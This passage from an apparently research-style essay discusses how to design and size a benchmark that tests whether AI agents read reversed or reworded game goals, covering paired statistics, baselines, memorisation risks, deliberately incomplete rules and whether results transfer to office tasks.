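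This measure can make a large problem look small. If an agent is right 95% of the time on every item in one wording and 85% in the other, the formula gives 0.01. If the agent always gives the same answer to an item within each wording, but its answers differ between wordings on one item in ten, the formula gives 0.10. Accuracy may have dropped by ten points in both cases, so the suite should also report the change in accuracy.

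Kaplan also tests his instrument on changes of known size, which he creates by training models on varying amounts of harmful advice. An equivalent here would be to put the reversed goal in 5% of the prompts without changing the answer key. If a reliable agent's goal accuracy doesn't fall by about five points, something is wrong with the suite.

He found that a model whose training data was three-quarters harmful answered much like one trained on good advice when its reasoning was on, but had clearly shifted when its reasoning was off. Reasoning could also hide a habit of assuming the usual goal, so a suite should test agents with reasoning on and off and report the setting.

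### How many games it takes

Suppose an agent judges 95% of games correctly in plain English and 90% as a story. How many games would a researcher need to detect that fall? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two sets of answers to the same questions. For answers that are simply right or wrong, it becomes

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2(\psi-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

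Here $\delta$ is the fall, 0.05, and $\psi$ is the share of games that the agent gets right in only one of the two wordings. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real fall, the squared term is about 7.85.

The share $\psi$ can't be smaller than the fall, which is 5%. If errors in one wording are unrelated to errors in the other, $\psi$ is $0.95\times0.10+0.05\times0.90$, or 14%. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, which deals with medical tests, gives the same two limits.

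| Games right in only one wording | Games needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 150 |
| 10% | 307 |
| 14% | 432 |

A cautious researcher would plan for 432 games. Using different games for the two wordings would take 432 for each, so pairing always needs fewer games, and it also needs fewer prompts if the same games tend to be hard in both wordings. McNemar's test is suitable for the results. It compares the number of games the agent gets right only in one wording with the number it gets right only in the other. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* recommends the mid-p version over the traditional exact test, which more often misses real differences.

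This calculation counts the eighteen versions of a game as a single unit. Miller shows that on a mathematics test with ten translations of each question, treating the translations as separate questions made the margin of error look about half its true size. Kaplan likewise groups the six paraphrases of each question.

Comparing several wordings at once requires even more games. If a researcher compares plain English with each of five other wordings and cuts the risk of a false alarm to 1% for each comparison, the number of games needed rises from 432 to 643. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such analyses, re-examined one public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking weren't significant after this kind of correction.

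Asking each question several times can reduce the number of games needed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, the randomness in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. If every game were equally difficult, which is the most favourable case, averaging five answers per wording would cut the number of games from 432 to 87. Miller advises against lowering a model's randomness setting to get steadier answers, because that can change the behaviour under study.

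A full run would be affordable, since two answers to one question about each of the eighteen versions of each of the 432 games come to 15,552 short replies.

### Baselines and familiar games

Running the rule interpreter on the renamed descriptions tests the suite itself, since any change in the interpreter's answers means the renaming introduced an error.

Another baseline would give the agent all the rules except the goal. An agent that always guesses the most familiar goal would be right on about a third of the versions of the four-square game, so an agent would have to beat that score to show that it reads the goal.

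Human readers would show which texts are too difficult or ambiguous to be fair. A reasonable target would be about 20 people per question, as Collins and colleagues used. Schlangen and colleagues report that on a different set of games, based on words and drawings, people averaged 86.9 out of 100 for quality and o3-mini averaged 82.2, so a perfect score may be the wrong standard. Each person should see only one version of a game, since someone who has just read the plain English version will use it to interpret the story version. If people also play the games, the suite can score their moves with the same solver it uses for the agents, as Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) did for three games in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*.

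The main protection against memorised answers is still Pell's idea of a public generator that produces unknown games. A suite could keep the random seeds secret until after each round of tests. The four-square game would be a poor choice for a real test once its answers were in print.

Old games can also give misleading results in less obvious ways. *Lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests models on six popular video games, including Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama whose dialogue fans have posted online. An earlier version of the paper, *lmgame-Bench* (2025), reported that models whose output was closer to the fans' transcripts also tended to play better. That link disappeared once the researchers masked names, paraphrased the text and required the models to reason.

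GENSTRAT looked for a similar effect from poker. If the models had relied on their knowledge of poker, the strong ones should have had their biggest advantage in games resembling simple forms of it. GENSTRAT found no such pattern after controlling for each game's complexity.

An agent could assume a familiar goal even in a new game, such as completing a line, because that wins so many other games. The suite would therefore still need the reversed versions.

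### Instructions with missing parts

The strongest objection to the project is that it tests the wrong kind of text. Most real instructions are incomplete, and no interpreter can check the result. An agent could get every item in the suite right and still delete the wrong files when someone asks it to tidy a shared folder.

Making some items deliberately incomplete could close part of the gap. Suppose the rules of the four-square game omit what happens when the board fills up without a pair, and the question is who wins on `X O X O`. The correct answer is that the rules don't specify a winner or a draw. An agent that confidently announces a draw has filled in the missing rule from experience, much as models did with the missing rules in farmers. The suite could count how often an agent points out a missing rule and how often it complains about rules that are complete, since an agent that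 questions everything would be tiresome to work with.

Harder items could state a purpose along with the goal, as in "This is for a small child, so keep the game going as long as you can". But no set of games can cover the way real requests depend on many facts about the person making them, because a designer who wrote all those facts down would have turned the request back into a complete goal.

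### Does it carry over to other work?

GENSTRAT provides the best evidence that performance on generated games carries over to other settings. The researchers drew ten new card games from the same generator and predicted each model's strength before any match. The predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.96. They then built six games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a contract negotiation. The ranking from the card games correlated at 0.95 with the combined results from these six.

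General ability might explain this, because a better model tends to be better at everything. To check, the researchers controlled for scores on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between chatbots' answers. The correlation was still 0.90, although with only ten models the true figure could be anywhere from 0.34 to 1.00. So skill at the card games seems to predict skill at other games beyond what general ability would predict. However, a negotiation with fixed payoffs is still a game, and these results measure how well models play rather than how well they read goals.

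The 2025 version of *Lmgame-Bench* went further by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simplified versions of Sokoban and Tetris and then testing it elsewhere:

| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Sokoban boards | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Blocksworld as text | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld on a grid | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
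| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

WebShop is the most relevant test, because the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a written request. The score improved a lot, but not necessarily because the model reads better. WebShop and the two training games all require a long series of actions, and the model may have become better at those. The Blocksworld results also suggest a cause other than better reading, since scores rose on the grid but hardly changed when the same kind of problem was given as text. The mathematics scores didn't improve, and the database scores fell.

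Nobody seems to have tested whether an agent that reads game goals accurately also follows unusual instructions at work. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by writing pairs of office tasks that have checkable results and differ in a word or two, such as booking the earliest or the latest free slot, or archiving the files a client has or hasn't approved. They would run the same agents on the suite and the office tasks, then check whether sensitivity to game goals predicts success on the less usual task in each pair. As in GENSTRAT, they would have to hold general ability constant, and with only a dozen agents the answer would be rough.
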